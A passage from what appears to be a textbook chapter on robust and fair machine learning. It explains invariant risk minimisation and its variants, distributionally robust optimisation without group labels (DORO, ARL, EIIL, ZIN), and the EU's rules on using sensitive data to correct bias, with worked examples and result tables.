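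Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, connected this to worst-case risk. They proved that if the distribution of $Y$ given some set of features $S$ is the same in every environment, then predicting $Y$ from $S$ alone minimises the worst-case squared error over all distributions that share this conditional distribution. The adversary can always choose a distribution in which the other features give no further information about $Y$ once $S$ is known, and using them there only adds error. The direct causes of $Y$ are such a set, provided that no intervention acts on $Y$ itself. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, presents the linear version as a way of defining causality, in which the causal coefficients are those that minimise the largest risk over all environments that neither act directly on $Y$ nor change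 how $Y$ depends on its causes.

The causal rule is also the only solution if interventions can set every input to any value. Nicolai Meinshausen proved this for linear rules, and Bing, Wahl and colleagues extended it to nonlinear ones in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023). In their proof, if a rule $f$ differs from the causal rule $f^*$ at some input $a$, the adversary sets the inputs to $a$. The risk of $f$ is then the noise variance plus $(f^*(a) - f(a))^2$, whereas the risk of $f^*$ never exceeds the noise variance.

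These theorems depend on strong assumptions, including that the relationship between $S$ and $Y$ also holds in the new environment, which no amount of training data can confirm. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and doubt that anyone could prove anything interesting about unseen environments without such an assumption. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) points out that if an unrecorded variable affects both $Y$ and its causes, the distribution of $Y$ given those causes may change between environments. That paper's method is designed only for moderate interventions, where the causal rule can be needlessly cautious. Even when many features have a stable relationship with $Y$, using all of them is not always the minimax choice. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a condition on the causal graph under which it is minimax.

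The stable rule can also have the lower average error if environments differ enough. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues studied a model in which an effect of $Y$ equals $\gamma Y$ plus noise, and each environment draws its own $\gamma$ at random. When $\gamma$ has mean zero, the stable rule's expected error is never higher than that of a rule fitted to the pooled data using every feature. With any other mean, the stable rule has the lower expected error once $\gamma$ varies enough.

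### One classifier for every environment

An earlier method, invariant causal prediction, searches for causes among the recorded features. It tests every subset of features to see whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in all environments, and keeps the features that appear in every subset that passes. Bühlmann describes its main guarantee, which is that with a chosen probability, such as 95%, all the features it keeps are true causes. But each added feature doubles the number of subsets, and the test is unsuitable for the example above because the noise in $Y$ varies. The method also makes little sense for photographs, since no single pixel causes the label "cow".

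IRM therefore lets the model construct its own features. A representation $\Phi$ yields an invariant predictor if one classifier $w$ is optimal on top of it in every training environment. For the usual losses, this means that the average label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$, is the same in all environments where the value $h$ occurs. If the environments are demographic groups, this closely resembles sufficiency. IRM looks for the most accurate such predictor:

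$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

Both parts are necessary. Without the constraint the problem is ERM, and without the risk term a representation that outputs 0 for every input could qualify. The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for a single $\Phi$ means solving a separate training problem in each environment. That is too slow for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty and called the result IRMv1:

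$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

In this version, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy classifier, a single number fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ would change if all the predictions were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. If the gradient is zero and the loss is convex, no rescaling of the predictions would reduce the risk in that environment. The constant $\lambda$ weights the penalty relative to the risk, and IRMv1 is the same as ERM when $\lambda = 0$.

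In the three-variable example, the penalty is zero in an environment if

$$\sigma^2\big[(1 - a_1 - a_2)(a_1 + a_2) + (1 - a_2)\,a_2\big] = a_2^2$$

This can hold at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if the bracket and $a_2$ are both zero. That leaves the stable rule, with a total risk of 30, and the rule that always predicts 0, with a total risk of 60. The stable rule has the lower risk, so two environments were enough to find it.

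However, this requires a very large $\lambda$. The ERM rule has a total risk of 1.9, and $\lambda$ must exceed about 41 before the stable rule scores better. Compromises between the two score better than either. Even at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$, the best rule gives $X_2$ a weight of about 0.03, so its risk would still be unbounded if $X_2$ could change without limit.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) replace the penalty with a game between environments. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of them all. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the model's risk in its own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, changing any one classifier alone cannot lower the risk in its environment. Ahuja and colleagues proved that, for many types of classifier, the average classifiers at these equilibria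 are exactly the invariant predictors. However, updating the classifiers in turn is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and accuracy kept oscillating in their experiments.

Bing and colleagues point out that reversibly scrambling a network's features leaves its predictions unchanged if the classifier undoes the scrambling. An invariant predictor therefore need not contain recognisable causes, and good predictions in new environments are no evidence that a network has found the real causal variables.

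### Equal risks instead of equal classifiers

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed a simpler signal in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). A model that relies on a spurious correlation has a higher risk where the correlation is weaker, so differences in risk between the training environments are a warning. Their method, REx, assumes that future shifts will resemble the differences between training environments but may be larger. It extends group DRO by letting the adversary use negative weights. The weights $q_e$ of the $m$ environments still sum to 1, but each may now be as low as $-b$:

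$$\max_q \; \sum_{e=1}^m q_e R_e(\theta) = (1 + mb)\,\max_e R_e(\theta) - b \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)$$

With $b = 0$ this is group DRO. With two environments and $b = 1$, the higher risk counts twice and the lower one counts minus once. If the risks are 0.2 and 0.3, the objective is 0.4, the risk in an imagined environment as far beyond the worse one as the worse one is beyond the better. As $b$ grows, the objective forces the risks to be equal. Krueger and colleagues found that a penalty on the variance of the risks was more stable and worked better:

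$$\beta\,\text{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\big) + \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)$$

Like an equality constraint, this version, V-REx, can level down by raising the risk in the best environment just to close the gap. Its purpose is different, because it equalises risk in order to do well in environments outside the training data.

Krueger and colleagues proved that requiring equal risk across environments yields the causal rule if the data include all the causes of $Y$, the environments differ only by interventions on the inputs, and the noise in $Y$ is equally large in every environment. In a linear model, three different interventions on each input are enough to guarantee this result.

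The three-variable example violates the condition on noise, so REx selects the wrong feature. The risk formula above gives equal risks at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1$. That rule predicts $Y$ from $X_2$ alone and has a risk of 1 in both environments, whereas the stable rule has risks of 10 and 20. REx cannot distinguish a model that fits an environment badly from an environment that is hard to predict, and neither can group DRO. In simulations where the noise in $Y$ varied between environments, IRM succeeded and REx did poorly.

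REx has an advantage over IRM when the inputs become more or less common but their relationship with the label stays the same. The best prediction for each input is then the same in every environment, so IRM's constraint is already satisfied and adds nothing to ERM. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST that combined such a shift with the usual change in colour, and V-REx beat IRM on each. Under severe shifts, IRM never did better than chance in 340 random choices of settings, and V-REx did better than chance in only 2% to 24% of them.

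### Results on Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label reverses at test time, and a model that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. The table shows accuracies in per cent, combining the results of Arjovsky and colleagues with those of Krueger and colleagues, who used the same settings.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
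| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| REx, negative weights | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Compared with ERM, IRMv1 loses about 17 points of training accuracy and gains about 50 points of test accuracy. Its test accuracy is within about six points of that of a network trained without colour. Group DRO hardly helps, because colour predicts the label well in both training environments and therefore in every mixture of them. When Ahuja and colleagues repeated the experiment, ERM reached 10.5% test accuracy and training on the worst environment reached 15.2%. IRM reached 62.8%, but with a standard deviation of 9.6 points over ten runs. One version of their game-based method reached 59.9% and varied much less.

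The figures for IRM and REx depend on information that a developer would not have. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues ran IRMv1 with many random settings, it usually had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the network that scored best on the training environments had a higher test loss than a model that always outputs 0.

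Krueger and colleagues also report results from DomainBed, a benchmark that tests models on unseen environments, with settings chosen using data from the training environments. On its version of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. The penalty can make a network rely less on colour, but so far choosing the right strength for it has required access to the test environment.

### Too few environments

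Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and each input mixes two sets of features. Invariant features have the same relationship with the label in every environment. Environmental features also depend on the label, but their average values differ between environments. If the mixing is linear and there are $d_e$ environmental features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor with more than $d_e$ training environments, apart from degenerate cases. With $d_e$ or fewer, some predictor that uses environmental features generally satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it instead.

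A case with two training environments and two environmental features shows why. Suppose that, for examples labelled +1, the features average 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. For examples labelled −1 the signs are reversed, and each feature has independent noise of variance 1. The first feature plus twice the second averages 5 in both environments, with the same noise, so this sum has a stable relationship with the label even though neither feature does. A classifier that uses only the sum passes IRM's test and, if the labels are balanced, is right 98.7% of the time. In a new environment where the averages are −3 and −1, it is right 1.3% of the time. A third training environment, with averages of 2 and 2, would have exposed the problem, because the sum averages 6 there.

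Each extra environment removes one such combination. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect images to have far more environmental features than environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models that also needs many environments, but two were often enough in their experiments. Results on Colored MNIST are weak evidence about cases with many spurious features, because it has only one.

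### When a small penalty proves little

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but isn't invariant in general. They defined a region around each training environment and a representation that keeps only the invariant features unless an input falls outside these regions, in which case it keeps all the features. With 100 environmental features, one choice of regions leaves at most four training examples in a million outside. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore tiny, and an ordinary dataset would be unlikely to contain any examples from outside the regions. In an environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every input falls outside the regions, and the predictor behaves as ERM would. If the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong about more than 97% of examples.

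The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that IRMv1's objective hardly penalises it, but it does not show that training a real network would produce one. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction works only when the environments barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them.

Their own counterexample is much simpler and does not rely on memorising. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape differs from the label in 10% of examples. Colour differs from it in 20% and 25% of examples in the two training environments, and in 90% in the test environment. The table gives each predictor's loss, which is half the squared error.

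| | ERM | IRM, exact constraint | IRMv1 as $\lambda \to \infty$ | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does. Its penalty tests only whether rescaling all the predictions together would help, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in that test. When shape and colour both point to +1, the average label is 0.946 in the first training environment, and IRMv1 predicts 0.956. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, the average label is 0.385, and it predicts 0.294. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, and these errors cancel exactly in the penalty. They also cancel in the second environment and every other environment of this type, so adding training environments need not help. IRMv1 would select the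 same predictor with any number of them in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 no longer had an advantage over ERM. The two had about the same test loss, whereas the two-bit calculation predicts that IRMv1 does worse.

Finite data cause another problem. In a different two-bit example, where IRMv1 finds the stable rule, Kamath and colleagues changed the rates of disagreement by at most half a percentage point, roughly as random sampling might. The only predictor that then satisfied exact invariance was the one that always outputs 0. A small $\lambda$ leaves the spurious feature in the predictor, but one that is too large can remove every feature.

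### Later work

Researchers have since tackled some of these problems separately. *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) lists several attempts, including a 2021 method that limits how much information the representation can carry and two objectives from 2022 for networks with more parameters than they need. It also cites a 2022 proof that models that fit every training example cannot be invariant. Sagawa and colleagues met a similar obstacle with group DRO before they regularised their networks. However, a 2023 paper proved that the IRM objective leads to robust predictors under suitable assumptions.

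Norman and Meir extend IRM to data without labels. Because there is no label to predict, they require the features to have the same distribution in every environment. Their linear method finds directions in which the data vary equally in all environments and keeps those with the most variation. In tests on altered MNIST digits, a neural network version separated the digit from marks that identified the environment, such as a white square in one corner.

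This requirement differs from IRM's, and it can exclude a cause. In the three-variable example, every weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$ varies more at $\sigma^2 = 20$ than at $\sigma^2 = 10$, so the linear method would keep nothing, not even $X_1$. Arjovsky and colleagues had rejected matching feature distributions for this reason. The 2025 work makes invariance usable on more kinds of data, but it does not close the gap between IRMv1's penalty and true invariance or reduce the number of environments IRM needs. It also still requires a record of which environment each example came from, which many datasets lack.

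## Groups that nobody has recorded

Many datasets lack the labels that group DRO and IRM need, often for legal reasons. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets extra conditions for collecting and using characteristics such as race. US rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions mostly for information needed to test compliance with fair lending rules. Lenders therefore have to treat groups fairly, usually without knowing who belongs to them.

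Group labels also cost money, and developers may not know in advance which ones they need. Waterbirds has background labels only because Sagawa and colleagues pasted in the backgrounds themselves. A company that runs a speech recogniser rarely knows its users' accents, even if the system fails on some of those accents.

Even where records exist, people may dispute the categories. Researchers who use the Adult income data sometimes divide people into Black and non-Black, and into male and female. This puts white, Asian and Native American people in one group and leaves no place for anyone who is neither male nor female. Environments can be disputed too. A medical image may come with a record of its hospital, department and device, and it is seldom obvious which should define the environment.

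### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

The EU's AI Act originally dealt with the conflict between privacy and fairness in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a wider permission in a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to the preamble, bias can arise outside the high-risk category, for instance in tools that score applications for public permits. The newly covered organisations may rely on the permission only if the possible bias is likely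 to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not oblige them to look for such bias.

Everyone who relies on the permission must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
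3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition makes the methods in this section legally relevant, because the permission doesn't apply if a developer can find and correct the bias without sensitive data. The fifth condition makes long-term monitoring harder, since a model may become biased again after the organisation has deleted the data.

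Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that on 21 October 2026 EU member states agreed their position on a separate "data omnibus", which would open more personal data to AI training and weaken data protection.

### Protecting every group above a minimum size

A developer who knows nothing about the groups can still protect all those above a chosen size. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, do this with a $\chi^2$ ball. Suppose a hidden group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. The adversary can reproduce it by giving each member a weight of $1/\alpha$ and everyone else a weight of 0. The $\chi^2$ divergence of this reweighting is

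$$\alpha\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)^2 + (1-\alpha)(0-1)^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

A ball with at least this radius contains the group and every larger group, so the worst-case risk over the ball is never below the risk of any of these groups. A radius of 4 is enough to protect any group that makes up at least a fifth of the population. Hashimoto and colleagues use $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 16 in this case, so their guarantee holds but is looser than necessary.

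For a ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case risk has a dual formula much like the one for conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\inf_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta; x, y) - \eta)_+^2\big]} \Big\}$$

Training then takes three steps:

1. Choose the smallest share $\alpha$ to protect, which fixes $\rho$.
2. Pick a threshold $\eta$ and train the model to minimise the average of $(\ell - \eta)_+^2$. Examples with a loss below $\eta$ have no influence, and the others count by the square of their excess.
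3. Try other thresholds and keep the model for which the expression in braces is lowest. For convex losses, a binary search finds the best threshold.

The guarantee is tight when members of the same group have similar losses. It is loose when high losses are scattered over all groups.

### How a service can lose its minority users

Hashimoto and colleagues were also concerned with what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on its users' data. People who get poor results tend to leave, so they contribute less data to the next version, which may then serve the remaining members of their group even worse. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, the model of this process is

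$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

where $\nu(R)$ is the fraction of users who stay when their group's risk is $R$, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

In one example from Hashimoto and colleagues, half of the users need the answer −1 and half need +1, but the service gives everyone the same number $\theta$. The loss is the squared error, and a fraction $e^{-R}$ of each group stays, where $R$ is the group's average loss. While the groups are equally large, ERM sets $\theta = 0$, both groups have a loss of 1, and both keep 37% of their users. They showed that this balance is unstable. Once one group is slightly larger, ERM moves $\theta$ towards that group's answer, so more of its members stay and more of the others leave.

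If both groups receive equal numbers of newcomers, a small imbalance grows by a factor of $3/e$ per round, or about 10%. $\theta$ approaches the larger group's answer, and the smaller group's loss approaches 4. Only about 2% of the smaller group's users then stay from one round to the next. Minimising the worst group's risk would keep $\theta$ at 0 whatever the groups' sizes. Both groups would then lose users at the same rate, and newcomers would soon restore the balance.

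In a simulation with two equally large groups, one linear classifier could classify both groups accurately, but the best classifier for either group did no better than chance on the other. ERM began with high accuracy on both groups. In most runs, its accuracy on one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, whereas DRO kept accuracy on that group at around 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion with tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowdworkers retyped tweets using one of ten systems, rated it and said whether they would keep using it. From 1,000 responses, the researchers estimated how the number of users in each group would change over time. With DRO instead of ERM, median satisfaction among minority users rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention rose from 70% to 85%. Results for the majority were slightly worse. This evidence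 is indirect because the researchers assigned participants to a dialect and simulated the later rounds instead of observing users of a real service.

DRO can keep a minority in the user base over many rounds only if the worst-case risk stays below a limit that depends on how users react to errors. Developers rarely know this limit.

### Wrong labels and unpredictable outcomes

A person's loss can be high because the model serves them badly, but also because their recorded label is wrong or the features cannot predict their outcome. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the model is right about everyone except 120 members of a minority, all correctly labelled. The model will appear to be wrong about 320 people, nearly two thirds of them because of labelling errors. An adversary that selects examples by loss alone will push the model to reproduce those errors.

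Hashimoto and colleagues recognised this danger and left open whether a method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. They also considered their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it treats as worst off may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much outliers affect DRO. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, two kinds of DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. They then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this four more times, removing 1,000 of the 5,049 examples in total. On the remaining data, DRO was stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, DRO became unstable again, while ERM barely changed.

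Deleting the examples that ERM fits worst could also delete a neglected group. Here, though, accuracy improved even on the worst-performing of four known demographic groups, so most of the deleted examples probably weren't necessary for accuracy on those groups.

Zhai and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, DORO, which repeats three steps:

1. Compute the losses in a small batch of examples and set aside the share $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses.
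2. Compute the worst-case risk on the rest, using CVaR or a $\chi^2$ ball.
3. Update the model to lower that risk, then draw a new batch. An example that the method set aside once may count the next time.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, over four overlapping groups for COMPAS and 16 for each of the other datasets.

| | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
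| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

On CelebA, CVaR reduced average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%, while DORO achieved 92.9%. On CivilComments, the confidence intervals of CVaR and DORO overlap.

The danger of trimming is that it discards the people DRO was supposed to protect. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so setting aside 1% could remove all of it. In the experiments, a share of 0.5% worked best, and worst-group accuracy fell when the share was too large. DORO's theoretical guarantee is also weak for small groups. Part of the bound on the worst group's risk is

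$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss. With $\alpha = 0.008$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, this is about $27\sigma$, which is too high to be of any use.

### An adversary that needs a pattern

Lahoti and colleagues try to avoid outliers by limiting what the adversary can single out. In their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), a second model reads each example's features and true label and outputs a number $f_i$ between 0 and 1. The two models then take turns:

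1. The adversary's outputs determine the weights of the $n$ examples: $\lambda_i = 1 + n f_i / \sum_j f_j$.
2. The learner changes its parameters to lower the weighted loss.
3. The adversary changes its own parameters to raise the weighted loss.

The 1 in the formula keeps every example in training. Dividing by the total prevents the adversary from raising the loss by making every weight larger. A linear adversary worked best on the small datasets in the experiments. Such a simple model might pick out part-time workers with high incomes as a group on which the learner makes many mistakes, but it can't pick out labelling errors scattered at random.

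Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) depends on the hidden group being correlated with the other features and the label. Such correlations can let a model discriminate, but ARL's adversary uses them to find people for whom the model performs poorly.

The table shows results after the researchers removed race and sex from the data. Each figure is the lowest area under the curve (AUC) among the demographic groups. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The last column shows results when each training example is weighted by the inverse of its true group's share.

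| | ERM | $\chi^2$ DRO | ARL | Weights from true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.876 |
| Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.772 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.679 |

ARL gained about a point over ERM on two datasets and lost more than a point on COMPAS. The gains are small, but Lahoti and colleagues chose all settings by overall AUC, so they used no group labels even for tuning. On the same two datasets, ARL also raised overall AUC by about a point.

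Lahoti and colleagues suggest that COMPAS is harder because its labels are noisy and its features reveal less about race. A linear model could predict race from the other features and the label with 61% accuracy on COMPAS and 90% on Adult. But about nine in ten people in Adult are not Black, so always guessing "not Black" would do equally well there, which weakens the comparison.

When the researchers flipped labels at random, ARL and DRO both performed worse. DRO was set to protect groups that made up at least 20% of the data, and its performance fell much further once more than 20% of the labels were wrong. But errors are not always random. If officials mislabel people from one neighbourhood more often, or outcomes there are harder to predict, a simple rule can identify the neighbourhood, and ARL will give it more weight.

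### Splitting the data to expose a shortcut

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, construct the missing environments from an ordinary model's mistakes. Their method, EIIL, works as follows:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed and give each training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2. Adjust these probabilities to make IRM's penalty for the reference model as large as possible.
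3. Draw each example's environment at random according to its probability.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model for Waterbirds uses only the background, the split that most violates invariance puts birds on their usual background in one environment and birds on the opposite background in the other. A water background always goes with the label "waterbird" in the first and "landbird" in the second, so no classifier that relies on the background can be right in both. On the real dataset, EIIL assigned most images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water to the same environment.

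An inferred split can be more useful than a recorded one. In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label differs little between the two training environments, which gives IRM only a weak signal. Splitting the examples by whether colour and label agree makes this difference as large as possible. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first two datasets and test accuracy for Colored MNIST, in per cent.

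| | ERM | Inferred split | True groups or environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |

On Waterbirds, the inferred split gave about three quarters of the improvement that group DRO achieves with true group labels, and average accuracy fell by less than half a point. A reference model that had not finished training worked better, which Creager and colleagues attribute to networks learning easy features such as background colour first. For CivilComments, they tuned all the methods by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so those results still depended on group labels.

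They also altered the Adult data so that sex and race predicted income strongly in the training data and the pattern was reversed in the test data. ERM classified 31.1% of the test examples correctly, ARL 61.3% and EIIL 78.8%. This test suits EIIL, which targets features whose link with the label changes. ARL was designed for a different problem, in which some groups have too few examples.

EIIL fails if the reference model has not learned the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the share of random label errors in Colored MNIST. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average, so shape is the better predictor when fewer than 15% of labels are wrong. With more than 20% wrong, ERM learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the true environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL was better than ERM but worse than IRM. Below 10%, ERM learned shape and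 performed well, but EIIL failed because its split made shape look unreliable. A hand-made reference model that used only colour worked at every level of error, but building one requires knowing the spurious feature in advance.

### Two explanations of the same data

A better algorithm could not remove this dependence on the reference model. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that features and labels alone are not enough to identify the invariant features. In their example, two different processes produce identical pooled data. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each feature agrees with the label.

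| | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, environment 1 | 75 | 80 |
| Shape, environment 2 | 75 | 70 |
| Shape, pooled | 75 | 75 |
| Colour, environment 1 | 80 | 85 |
| Colour, environment 2 | 90 | 85 |
| Colour, pooled | 85 | 85 |

In both processes, the errors in predicting the label from shape are independent of the errors in predicting it from colour, so each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency in both pooled datasets. An algorithm that sees only pooled data has to treat the two datasets alike, and whichever feature it relies on will be the wrong one in one case. Lin and colleagues proved that this ambiguity arises very generally.

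They then built both datasets from images of digits and, in the test data, reversed the link between the spurious feature and the label. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL succeeds on the usual version of Colored MNIST because ERM relies on the spurious feature there. When ERM does not rely on the spurious feature, EIIL does far worse than ERM.

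Lin and colleagues propose using something already recorded about each example, such as its date or location, as the extra information instead of a full set of environment labels. They call this $Z$. Their method, ZIN, converts $Z$ into probabilities that the example belongs to each of $K$ environments. It also trains a shared classifier and a separate classifier for each environment, all on the same representation. If the separate classifiers have lower losses than the shared one, the representation contains a feature whose relationship to the label varies between environments. Training adjusts the environment probabilities to maximise this difference in loss and the representation to minimise it.

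Dates would resolve the example above if the link between colour and label had changed over the years but the link between shape and label had not. They would not help if neither link had changed, and they would mislead the method if both had. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, ZIN performed about as well as IRM given the true environments.

### Uncertain group labels

A developer who trains a model without group labels still needs some to check the result. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to evaluate in an application with no demographic data. Zhai and colleagues used group labels to decide when to stop training, and none of the label-free stopping rules they tried was satisfactory.

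A common substitute is to guess people's groups, for instance from names and postcodes. Wrong guesses can hide much of a disparity. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people are in group B and the rest are in group A, the model's error rate is 30% in B and 5% in A, and the guess is wrong for a random tenth of each group. The people guessed to be in B are then 900 from B and 900 from A, so their error rate is about 17.5%, compared with about 5.3% for the people guessed to be in A. The measured gap is about 12 percentage points, when the true gap is 25.

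| | Members of A | Members of B | Model's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed A | 8,100 | 100 | 435 | 5.3% |
| Guessed B | 900 | 900 | 315 | 17.5% |

The guesses are 90% accurate, yet half of the people guessed to be in B belong to A, and the gap in error rates shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 12. A developer who knows how often the guesses are wrong can recover the true rates by solving two equations, provided that wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's errors. Without that assumption, the same table is compatible with any error rate in B from 0% to 41.5%. The assumption can easily fail, for instance if postcodes identify only those members of B who live in segregated neighbourhoods and the model has a different error rate for them than for the rest of B.

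Using probabilities instead of guesses can still give the wrong error rate. Everyone in the guessed group B has a 50% chance of being in B, and everyone in the guessed group A has a chance of about 1.2%. If each person counts towards B's error rate in proportion to this probability, the estimate is 16.3%, which is even further from 30%. The probabilities are correct, but they do not reflect that people the model gets wrong are more likely to belong to B. Probabilities that account for everything the loss depends on, including the true label, would give the right group risk on average.

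A mixture model can supply such probabilities without any guesses about names. It assumes that the data come from $K$ hidden groups, each with its own distribution $p_k$ and share $\pi_k$. The probability that example $i$ belongs to group $k$ is then

$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(x_i, y_i)}$$

The usual algorithm starts with a guess at the distributions, computes these probabilities from it, re-estimates the distributions using the probabilities as weights, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change. A developer can then calculate each hidden group's risk as a weighted average and train the model to reduce the highest.

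In the original two-group example, where A is 90% of the population with mean 0 and B is 10% with mean 2, suppose the values in each group are normally distributed. A person with a value of 1 has a 10% chance of belonging to B, rising to 45% at a value of 2 and 86% at a value of 3. The weighted averages give both groups' risks correctly, even though the model cannot confidently identify most members of B.

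That accuracy depends on the assumed distributions. If the population were a single group with a long tail of high values, a model with two normal distributions would divide it in two, and training would then protect a group that does not exist. The hidden groups also may not correspond to sex, race or any other category that matters morally, and only people who know about the individuals in the data can tell whether they do.

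## From the worst group to the worst input

The adversary in group DRO changes how common each group is but not the examples themselves. A separate line of research lets the adversary alter the examples. Neural networks are easy to fool this way, since a change to a photograph that no person would notice can make a network misclassify it with high confidence. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. The same idea leads to a definition of fairness under which a model fails if it scores an applicant differently when only the name on the CV changes.

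### Training on altered inputs

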